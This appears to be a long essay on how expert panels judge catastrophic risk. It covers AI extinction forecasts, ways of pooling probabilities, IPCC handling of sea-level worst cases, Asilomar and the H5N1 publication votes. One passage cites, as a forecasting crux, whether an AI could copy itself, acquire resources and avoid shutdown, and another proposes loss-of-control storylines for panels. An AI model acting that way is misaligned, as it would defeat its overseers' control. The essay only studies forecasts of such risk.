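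Researchers' views on policy may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. The questions are too different to establish a trend. Support for a slowdown is also a poor substitute for a probability, because one person might favour it at a 1% chance of catastrophe, another only at 30%, and a third to protect jobs.

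### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents spend a few minutes on each answer and never have to defend it. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know what would happen if people with opposing views had months to argue, so it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in one of those threats or in existential risk generally.

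The participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute next mixed the teams so that each side had to answer the other's arguments. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning, and its members could revise their forecasts once more. Nobody could know in 2022 which forecasts about 2100 were right, so the institute also rewarded participants for persuasive explanations and for predicting other people's forecasts. The short-term questions, which it could score, are a separate test.

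Grace and colleagues give each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct by 2100, with a 95% confidence interval for that median.

| Group | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

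The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' interval is wide enough that a different handful of experts could have produced a ratio of two or of twenty. Individual answers varied far more than the medians, from less than one in a million near the bottom to 37% near the top. Extinction here meant a world population below 5,000, so these figures can't be compared directly with Grace's, which include disempowerment.

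The groups disagreed most about AI, and months of debate and millions of written words hardly brought them closer. This surprised Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues, who ran the tournament. One would normally expect two capable groups who share their evidence and want to be accurate to converge somewhat. The superforecasters could explain the gap by saying that people who fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers, and the experts could say that the superforecasters didn't know enough about AI.

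The first explanation doesn't easily account for the nuclear and biological experts, who had not chosen AI as a career but still gave a median probability five times the superforecasters'. They may, however, have been drawn to catastrophes in general. The second explanation doesn't account for why the superforecasters remained unpersuaded after the experts had months to teach them. The tournament doesn't settle which group to believe, but it shows that the gap isn't a misunderstanding that a good discussion would clear up, which matters for panels because they usually work by discussion.

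### Looking for the questions that divide the two sides

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents design or carry out together so that neither side can later object to the method. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the larger risk.

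By the end, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, both close to where they had begun. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Both groups thought AI would very probably surpass people at cognitive work by 2100, so their disagreement was not mainly about whether powerful AI was possible. They were much closer on a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, to which the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how quickly and how completely things could go wrong.

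The most useful crux was whether METR (a nonprofit that tests AI systems) or a similar body would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But even learning the answer would close only a small part of the gap.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose a sceptic who puts the catastrophe at 0.12% gives METR a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion. Her estimate after a "yes" can't be more than 1.2%, because 10% of 1.2% is already 0.12%. If she planned to jump to 10% after a "yes", her estimate today would have to be at least 1%. So a sceptic whose figures are consistent would change her estimate greatly only after something she now thinks very unlikely, not after a single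 test result that many people half expect.

The exercise still recorded what evidence would change participants' minds and by roughly how much, which the International AI Safety Report does not do. When the answer to a question becomes known, readers can check whether the experts revised their estimates as they had said they would. But the exercise had 22 participants, so it shows how some well-informed people disagree, and its medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

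### A panel that answers repeatedly

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same people repeatedly over several years. It started in the summer of 2025 with more than 300 experts from AI research, industry, economics and policy, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its questions concern ordinary, checkable effects of AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and to provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. The great majority of the forecasts were far less extreme than the warnings from the heads of AI companies.

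The 2025 report also attributes about half of the variation to disagreement among experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Discussion might reduce the disagreement, but the uncertainty would remain even if all the experts held identical views.

A careful survey can easily be misreported. *Introducing LEAP* announced that the average expert saw a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance of "rapid" progress, with AI writing prize-worthy novels, outdoing any software engineer and finding new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this didn't match the question, and the institute later corrected its wording. The survey had asked which of three descriptions would best match AI in 2030. A description can be the closest match without coming true in full, so the 23% was not the probability that AI would do everything in the "rapid" description.

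*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the panel's eighth round, covers the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI's overall effect on society and near-term progress on METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. For the first time, the institute also repeated a question from the first round. Asking the same people again is the simplest way to learn whether new evidence has changed their views. Readers could not learn this from the sentence that stayed unchanged in two editions of the Safety Report. Grace's surveys are weaker at measuring such changes because each one draws a new sample.

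### Combining ten estimates into one

A survey's headline figure usually depends on pooling, or combining several experts' probabilities into one. Suppose nine experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 20%. The median is 0.1%, while the mean is (9 × 0.1% + 20%) ÷ 10, or 2.09%.

Some forecasters prefer a third method, the geometric mean of odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.1% becomes about 0.001 and 20% becomes 0.25. The pooled odds for n experts are

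(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

which in this case is (0.001001⁹ × 0.25)^(1/10), or about 0.00174. Converted back to a probability, that is about 0.17%. The same ten answers can therefore support a headline of one in 1,000, one in 575 or one in 48.

Each method makes an assumption about the tenth expert. The median does not reflect how worried she is, and would still be 0.1% if she had said 99%. The mean is right if one of the ten has the correct model of the world and nobody knows which, because the chance of catastrophe is then the average across the ten possibilities. However, one reckless answer can dominate it, since her 20% contributes 2 of the 2.09 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when the experts have separate pieces of evidence and similar judgement. But it becomes zero if even one expert answers exactly 0%, as seven participants in the persuasion tournament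 did for AI extinction.

No formula can determine which assumption holds. Ignoring the tenth expert would be foolish if she is the only one who has worked on the control of AI systems, but using the mean would be a mistake if she is merely excitable. The same problem arises with the real answers to Grace's first question, where the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so advocates on either side can truthfully quote the number that suits them. Publishing all ten estimates takes no extra work, and a reader learns more from seeing nine at 0.1% and one at 20% than from any of the three pooled figures.

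### Whether the numbers should influence policy

Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case against using these figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). AI extinction has no past cases to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from, so its probability can only be estimated by personal judgement, which they considered little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

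They also doubted that a good record of predicting elections and wars is much evidence of skill at predicting events that are extremely rare or have never happened. They suspected that the published estimates are too high. People tend to overstate tiny probabilities, as the lightning test suggests, and those who study AI risk may have chosen the subject because it frightened them.

Their last argument is that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They favoured policies that make sense whether the risk is high or negligible.

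Grace replies that policy decisions already rest on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a safety measure would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The measure is worth its cost if the chance without the measure is above 0.02%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, without having asked anyone what the chance is. Grace would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision.

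This is a good answer to the claim that a government can do without probabilities, but a weaker one to the claim that these particular probabilities are bad. If the experts' figures depend mostly on how the question is worded, a minister who uses them replaces an unexamined guess with a misleading one that looks scientific. In the example, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% both easily justify the measure, while the one in 15 million that the public gave after thinking about lightning does not. The decision depends on whether careful forecasters are prone to the same error as the public, which researchers could test.

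The political argument has a similar weakness. Reasonable people can reject the belief that AI is safe enough to leave alone, just as they can reject the belief that it is dangerous enough to restrict. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments must publicly justify restricting AI, since they normally have to justify interfering but not holding back. But if the sceptics are wrong, people who never accepted the risk will bear it too.

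Published figures can also influence later ones. Kauk asked 241 large language models Grace's first question and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concluded that the answers were probably not independent judgements and could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people. If an official checks a survey result against a chatbot, the chatbot's answer may come from the same survey. Panel members who have seen the 5% figure many times may also be repeating it, so researchers who poll them should collect their reasons as well as their numbers.

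Grace calls the figures rough estimates and does not ask policymakers to put much weight on their exact values. She thinks the usual response should be a more thorough study of the danger. She also uses the figures for a narrower purpose, to correct the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The surveys are strong enough for that, because even if the true median among researchers were 1% rather than 5%, thousands of them would have given an estimate of risk that no regulator would accept for a power station or an airliner.

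## Whether consensus procedures understate the worst cases: the climate record

Climate scientists have written joint assessments for governments since 1990, long enough to compare some of the early projections with what happened. Their experience bears on a common worry that an AI panel whose members must agree on every statement will leave out the worst outcomes some of them think possible. The IPCC, which produces the climate assessments, defines terms such as "likely" as probability ranges, and in 2021 it published figures for a disaster that its scientists could neither model well nor rule out. AI panels have mostly avoided both practices.

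### How the IPCC states uncertainty

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules. Authors first judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement about it is low, medium or high. They then use both judgements to assign a level of confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence describes how well supported a finding is, and readers are not supposed to treat it as a probability.

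When authors can estimate a probability from data, models or elicited expert views, they may use likelihood terms, each with a fixed probability range.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event with a 0.5% chance counts as unlikely, very unlikely and exceptionally unlikely at once. The bottom of the scale is also too coarse for the rarest events, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both one chance in 200 and one in a billion. Using this scale would have made the AAAI panel's "low likelihood" clearer, but still ambiguous if the panel meant a probability below 1%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a numerical range when they have enough information for one.

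They also recognize that reports can overlook worst cases. Because risk depends on consequences as well as probability, they encourage authors to report on the tails of a distribution, the extreme outcomes at either end. They warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, and suggest that members write down their own estimates before any discussion.

But the same rules make it hard to put a number on anything poorly understood. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors are supposed to say so without giving a confidence level or a likelihood. A danger that nobody can model may therefore appear without a figure, next to a better-understood danger that has one.

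### What governments change and what readers misread

According to the IPCC, once governments have approved a summary line by line, authors may change the underlying chapters only to correct minor errors or make them consistent with the summary. The session that approved the 2023 synthesis report ended 49 hours late, and IISD reported concerns that it had not been inclusive. According to a journalist's account in EcoWatch, *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change during the negotiations, Saudi Arabia objected, and the summary did not include the line.

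Katharine Mach and her team found that government review generally made these summaries longer, though text on a very sensitive political issue might become shorter, according to Carnegie Science. Such shortening is some evidence of political pressure on particular sentences, but it doesn't show that governments remove the worst cases. Scientists who still disagree also have a formal outlet, because IPCC (2024) requires review editors to ensure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain.

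Readers can misunderstand even wording that everyone has approved. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, had 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 climate report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. When the sentences contained only words, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, although the official range is below 10%. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%, although it means at least 90%. Letting people consult the IPCC's table of ranges helped only a little. Printing the range next to each term helped more, lowering the median for "very unlikely" to 17%.

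*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages and found the same drift towards 50%. It recommends that the IPCC print numbers alongside its probability terms every time and change the ranges to fit how people ordinarily use those terms.

This misreading weakens confident warnings, but it makes rare dangers sound more probable than intended. A different problem can make readers take rare dangers less seriously. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "there is a small possibility". In an experiment with 481 people, both suggested a chance of roughly 20%. But 48% of the people who read "unlikely" thought the scientist using it was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with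 22% for "a small possibility".

Juanchich and colleagues also tested the phrase "the likelihood is low", which is close to what the AAAI panel wrote. When asked to complete a sentence containing it, 86% of participants chose a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 21% for "there is a small possibility". In another experiment, the wording did not change how concerned people felt, so its effect on policy may be small. Still, a panel that wants officials to prepare for a rare event should probably avoid using "unlikely" on its own.

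### The ice that the 2007 range left out

The best-known complaint that a consensus report left out the worst case concerns the IPCC's fourth assessment. Its 2007 summary projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century, mainly from melting mountain glaciers and the expansion of seawater as it warms. The projection left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because the ice-sheet models of the time could not simulate it reliably.

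There were already signs that the omission might matter. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, a sheet of floating ice on the Antarctic Peninsula, broke up in about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then flowed faster, apparently because the shelf was no longer holding them back. The models captured neither the collapse nor its effect on the glaciers. West Antarctica has enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 m.

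Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, a 2013 article that drew on interviews with the scientists involved, describe four options that the authors had:

- use the existing models and explain their faults;
- publish several rough estimates side by side;
- present the range as a probable lower bound;
- leave the acceleration out.

The authors chose the last option, with a small allowance for ice continuing to flow at about its recent rate. Several told the interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Work on rougher methods was just appearing, and much of it had not yet passed peer review.

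Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, thought the 2007 report's sea-level range was misleading. They argued that policymakers fix on whatever number a summary contains, and now needed to hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may play down. The top of the range had been higher in the 2001 report, at 88 cm, so anyone comparing the two would have thought the danger had shrunk, just as observations of the ice were becoming more worrying. The 2001 summary had also estimated how much the West Antarctic ice sheet might add to sea level in later centuries, but the 2007 summary did not mention that ice sheet.

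In passages that Grist reprinted, Oppenheimer and colleagues compared the case to the ozone layer. From 1974 scientists projected ozone decline with models that left out chemical reactions most researchers had discounted. In 1985 other scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica, which those reactions were later found to explain. Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that panels ask experts for their judgements where models fail, and that small, possibly competing teams write short reports on special risks such as the ice sheets.

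According to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science* called several of the critics' statements misleading. The 2007 summary had warned that faster ice flow could add 10 to 20 cm to the upper sea-level figures, and that larger values could not be excluded. The critics were right that people repeat a range much more often than the warning attached to it. Their case for blaming the search for consensus was weaker, because a scientist working alone would have had the same inadequate models. But individual scientists soon published rough estimates of up to 2 m, so anyone willing to accept a less reliable method could have produced a number.

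### The storyline in the 2021 report

The 2021 report, the first part of the sixth assessment, gave a likely range of sea level rise for each emissions scenario. For very high emissions, it also included a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", an account of how a much worse outcome could come about. In it, Antarctic ice shelves disintegrate early, the ice behind them becomes unstable over wide areas, and Greenland loses ice faster than expected.

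| Sea-level rise under very high emissions | By 2100 | By 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.98–1.88 m |
| Low-likelihood, high-impact storyline | Nearly 2 m | Nearly 5 m |

A 2019 elicitation of ice-sheet specialists provided part of the evidence for the higher figures. Confidence in those figures was low, but a sea-level rise that large could not be ruled out because of deep uncertainty about the ice.

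An engineer designing a coastal nuclear power station can now check whether it would survive a 2 m rise in sea level, while a council planning a seaside car park can use the likely range. In 2007, the highest figure the engineer would have found was 59 cm, with a caveat. Because the 2 m storyline has no probability, the engineer can't work out from it how much extra protection is worth paying for. Some readers will also take "low confidence" to mean "low probability", although the IPCC's rules treat them as separate things.

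### Whether scientists avoid drama

Brysse and colleagues see the 2007 range as part of a pattern they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, and so ask for stronger evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than a mild one. A sincere effort to be careful therefore biases estimates toward milder outcomes.

Their main evidence comes from comparing projections with events. The IPCC's 2001 report projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank much faster than in any of the models the fourth assessment used. No IPCC projection up to then had allowed for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The IPCC made fewer errors in the other direction,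 such as its first report's forecast of more warming than occurred.

Brysse and colleagues also describe how scientists can be criticized for sounding an alarm. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was unexpectedly warm, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic hole, later suggested in an interview that many climate scientists' best guesses had been worse than those in the IPCC's report.

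The evidence is suggestive but thin. Most of the comparisons include sea level, and several use overlapping data, so there are fewer independent cases than there seem to be. A model that omits a process that mainly adds water to the sea will underestimate sea level rise whether or not its makers are cautious. Some comparisons also covered short periods. Brysse and colleagues counted the rapid growth of carbon dioxide emissions in the 2000s, which followed the highest scenarios, as another underestimate, but that growth later slowed.

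The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, called the examples "weak tea". He thought they showed a preference for what scientists could calculate, rather than a fear of drama. Plenty of researchers had made dramatic predictions, he wrote, including one that Arctic sea ice was about to vanish, which he had criticised for having no physical basis. A commenter on the post, signing as "stefan", replied that such researchers were exceptions, that colleagues ridicule people who stick their necks out, and that writing by consensus favours the lowest common denominator.

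Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted the confidence and likelihood terms in the fifth assessment's volume on physical science and found its language "remarkably conservative". But cautious wording is a mistake only if the findings hold up more often than the wording implies, and a word count doesn't measure how often they do.

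### How agreement can remove the extremes

For their book *Discerning Experts* (2019), Oppenheimer, Oreskes and five colleagues studied assessments of acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet, using documents and interviews with the scientists who took part. They found that participants felt a strong need to speak with one voice, partly because they feared that officials would mistake open disagreement for ignorance. That pressure could lead an assessment to understate the worst cases whatever the temperament of its members.

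*The Learned Conservatism of Climate Scientists* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) discusses an essay in which three of the book's authors give an example. Suppose most scientists think some quantity lies between 1 and 10, and a few think it could be as high as 100. Everyone accepts that it could be between 1 and 10, so that range becomes the consensus, which leaves out the possibility of 100 even though nobody has disproved it.

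The same process would remove unusually mild possibilities, so it need not bias the central estimate. It can still badly understate the expected harm. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the sea rises by 0.5 m, a 10% chance of 0.2 m and a 10% chance of 2 m, and that damage grows with the square of the rise. The three outcomes then do 25, 4 and 400 units of damage, and the expected damage is

0.8 × 25 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 400 = 60.4

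A panel that reported only the middle outcome would suggest damage of 25, less than half the expected damage, even though it had left out one outcome on each side. Two-thirds of the expected damage comes from the worst outcome, which has a 10% chance.

In "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper, Luke Kemp of Cambridge and ten colleagues extended the complaint to what researchers choose to study. They argued that scientists had dangerously neglected catastrophic outcomes such as societal collapse, and cited a count showing that IPCC reports mentioned warming of 3 °C or more far less often than its probability would justify. They asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change. One of them, Kristie Ebi, had helped write the 2010 rules on uncertainty. Their case for more research is stronger than the count they cited, because the number of mentions doesn't measure estimated risk.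 A panel might discuss mild warming more often because governments asked about it, as they did after the Paris Agreement set a goal of 1.5 °C.

### Evidence of exaggeration

Climate research has also leaned towards extreme outcomes in at least one important respect. Thousands of studies used the RCP8.5 scenario, in which emissions keep growing for most of the century, largely because the world burns much more coal. Many described it as "business as usual". Its creators had attached no likelihood to it and had not intended it as the most likely future, according to a Carbon Brief article quoted in Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argues in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?* that treating the scenario this way biased the research long before IPCC authors summarised it.

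The 2021 report also used a successor to RCP8.5 for its sea-level storyline, although it noted that researchers considered such high emissions improbable. The figures of 2 m and 5 m are therefore based on both improbably high emissions and an improbable response from the ice. This is reasonable for a worst case, as long as readers know that it is one.

Some of the newest climate models also ran too hot. In a number of them, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warmed the planet by more than 5 °C. The 2021 report compared the models with other evidence, including measured warming and the climates of the distant past, and judged 2.5 to 4 °C to be the likely range. Its projections of future temperature were lower than a simple average of the models' projections would have been. Good evidence supported this adjustment, although its direction alone could have suggested that the report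 was playing down the risk.

Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from all six IPCC assessments and from newspapers. They found that the summaries for policymakers leaned towards the severe end of the more detailed technical summaries, mostly by emphasising the higher figures within a range the scientists had already accepted. They also found that newspapers leaned further towards the severe end than the summaries for policymakers did.

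Pielke reports that the shift from technical summary to policymakers' summary was between 4% and 13% of the largest possible shift. It peaked in 2007, at an average of about a quarter of a point on a scale from −2 to +2. He thinks this directly contradicts the least-drama hypothesis.

This study is good evidence against the idea that governments and authors tone down the science when they write the summary. But it compares one text with another, while Brysse and colleagues compared projections with what happened. A summary of the 2007 report could have stressed 59 cm of sea-level rise instead of 18 cm, and counted as severe in this study, while still omitting the acceleration of the ice. Both findings can be true if scientists leave poorly understood dangers out of a range and then emphasise its upper end.

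### Plans for the next assessment

In early 2025, governments meeting in Hangzhou, China, agreed on the outline of the seventh assessment's volume on physical science. It includes a chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points. The sixth assessment spread this material over several chapters. A separate chapter makes it harder for authors to omit a danger just because it doesn't fit a model, but it is less than the special report that Kemp and his colleagues wanted.

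The work has not gone smoothly. Merner (2025), who attended the Hangzhou meeting for the Union of Concerned Scientists, complained in *Delays and Disagreements* of weakened scientific language and a lack of urgency. In 2026 scientists working on the new reports warned about funding, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*. Researchers have also revised the emissions scenarios for the next round of studies. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, quoted by Media Matters, attributed the revision to changes in the world over the past 15 years. Future reports may therefore focus less on extreme emissions and more on extreme responses by the climate.

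### What carries over to AI

An AI panel that followed the IPCC's rules strictly would probably not publish a probability for loss of control. It would instead have to report that the evidence is limited and agreement is low, roughly as the International AI Safety Report does. But the rules would also require it to explain what the outcome depends on and which indicators to watch.

The storyline is the more useful method to borrow. A panel could describe one specific way in which people might lose control of AI systems, including the capabilities, access and failures of oversight it would require, and state that its members could not rule it out. Sceptics could sign this without accepting that the event was likely. Governments could then test their emergency plans against the storyline, as a coastal engineer tests a design against a 2 m rise in sea level.

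Consensus should also remove extremes from reports on AI, because the effect comes from requiring people to sign the same text, whatever the subject. The effect may even be stronger for AI. Climate scientists who disagree about ice at least share the same measurements and much of the same physics, so they can agree on a good deal before they reach the extremes.

Climate scientists can also use physics to rule out some disasters. Schmidt could rule out a sudden release of methane large enough to transform the climate, partly because the Arctic doesn't hold enough methane and partly because earlier warm periods there had not triggered one. The past also gives reason for concern, since about 125,000 years ago the sea was probably 4 to 6 m higher than in the 20th century. AI researchers have no comparable limits on what a future system could do and no earlier period of advanced AI to examine,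 so it is harder for them to confirm or rule out a worst case.

Climate scientists can also discover their mistakes gradually. Within a few years of the 2001 report, sea level was rising faster than projected, long before the worst outcomes could arrive. AI researchers can track capabilities in a similar way, but a loss of control might give much less warning.

The 2007 error also does not show which way AI panels are likely to be wrong. People who knew about the missing ice could guess the direction of that mistake, because the ice could be expected mostly to raise the sea. An AI panel could be wrong in either direction. Its members may be overlooking a way systems could improve very quickly, or underestimating how well companies and governments would respond to the first serious failures.

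## How biosecurity panels judge events with little or no record

Biologists have several times had to judge dangers that their own research might create and that no one had yet seen. Like those biologists, AI panels have no long series of measurements to draw on, and the specialists who understand the danger best are often the people whose work is in question.

### Asilomar and graded precautions

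In the early 1970s biochemists learned to combine DNA from different species. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that many of them had less experience managing biological risks than microbiologists did. Nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other molecular biologists published a letter asking colleagues to stop some of this work voluntarily until an international meeting could assess it. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the moratorium covered two types of experiment, and the scientists asked only for caution about a third.

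About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. They replaced the moratorium with rules requiring scientists to plan for containment from the start and match its strength to the estimated risk. *CRISPR as agent* describes the four levels of physical containment they settled on. Nobody could calculate the risks, so the participants expected the estimates to be intuitive at first and to improve as knowledge grew, according to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as scientists gained experience without the accidents people had feared.

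Because the scientists graded the precautions, they didn't have to agree on a probability. Two people can agree that one experiment is more dangerous than another even if their estimates of the danger differ by a factor of a thousand. But the approach depends on learning from early mistakes, which is reasonable only if those mistakes are likely to be small. A few years without an accident are also weak evidence about an accident that might happen once in a thousand years.

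The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that people were already asking whether the new methods would lead to genetic engineering of humans. Leaving these topics out made it easier to reach agreement in a few days. Even so, *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material* reports that the "consensus" was the view of a large majority of those present, not of everyone. The AAAI panel met at the same place, Asilomar, in 2009 but proposed no comparable set of precautions.

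### The split vote on bird flu

The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the government on research that people could misuse. In autumn 2011 it reviewed two unpublished papers, one from Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. Both groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often study in place of people. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, though some mild cases had probably gone uncounted.

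In December the board recommended that journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* later called this advice unprecedented. Berns and Casadevall explained the decision in *Science*, writing in *Adaptations of Avian Flu Virus Are a Cause for Concern* that the board had found the potential risk of public harm "to be of unusually high magnitude". The board had considered the intentions and abilities of people who might want to do harm, and how well prepared health services were. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 39 flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

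The researchers then revised their papers and presented new data at a World Health Organization meeting. The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012 and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage cooperation with countries where H5N1 was circulating. The minority thought the viruses in Fouchier's paper did appear to be both.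 They doubted the information would help much soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread. They also thought too much attention to laboratory mutations might even distract people from more important ones in nature.

The board did not publish a probability, but readers know that a third of the voting members dissented and why. Much of the disagreement was about what the altered virus could do, which is partly a factual question. None of the AI panels has published anything as informative about its divisions over loss of control. Horvitz and Selman reported only "overall skepticism", and the International AI Safety Report attributes its positions to unnamed experts.

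One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, also objected to how the meeting had been run. He did not publish his objection. He sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, an NIH official, and shared it with the rest of the board, and somebody leaked it. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), Osterholm thought officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result, though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. He complained that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken. (Osterholm directs the centre that publishes CIDRAP News.)

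Patterson rejected the charge in a letter described in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week earlier and had not commented. She also wrote that he had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself, and that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented the surveillance perspective.

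Her reply answers the complaint about speakers fairly well, but it deals less well with a complaint about the choices members were given. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials had in effect ruled out the board's original recommendation, which was to show the full details only to vetted experts. Patterson said that discussions after December had concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, if at all. That may well be true, but it left members to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A member who still preferred to limit access to experts could have voted either way, so the 12 votes do not show that 12 members judged the risk to be low.

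### Two estimates of the same accident

People who study such experiments also worry that a researcher could catch an altered virus and start a pandemic by accident. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza and two related groups of coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more dangerous in mammals. Two supporters of the pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, then published a calculation to show that the risk could be estimated. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied three quantities:

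expected deaths = chance of an infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × deaths if it does

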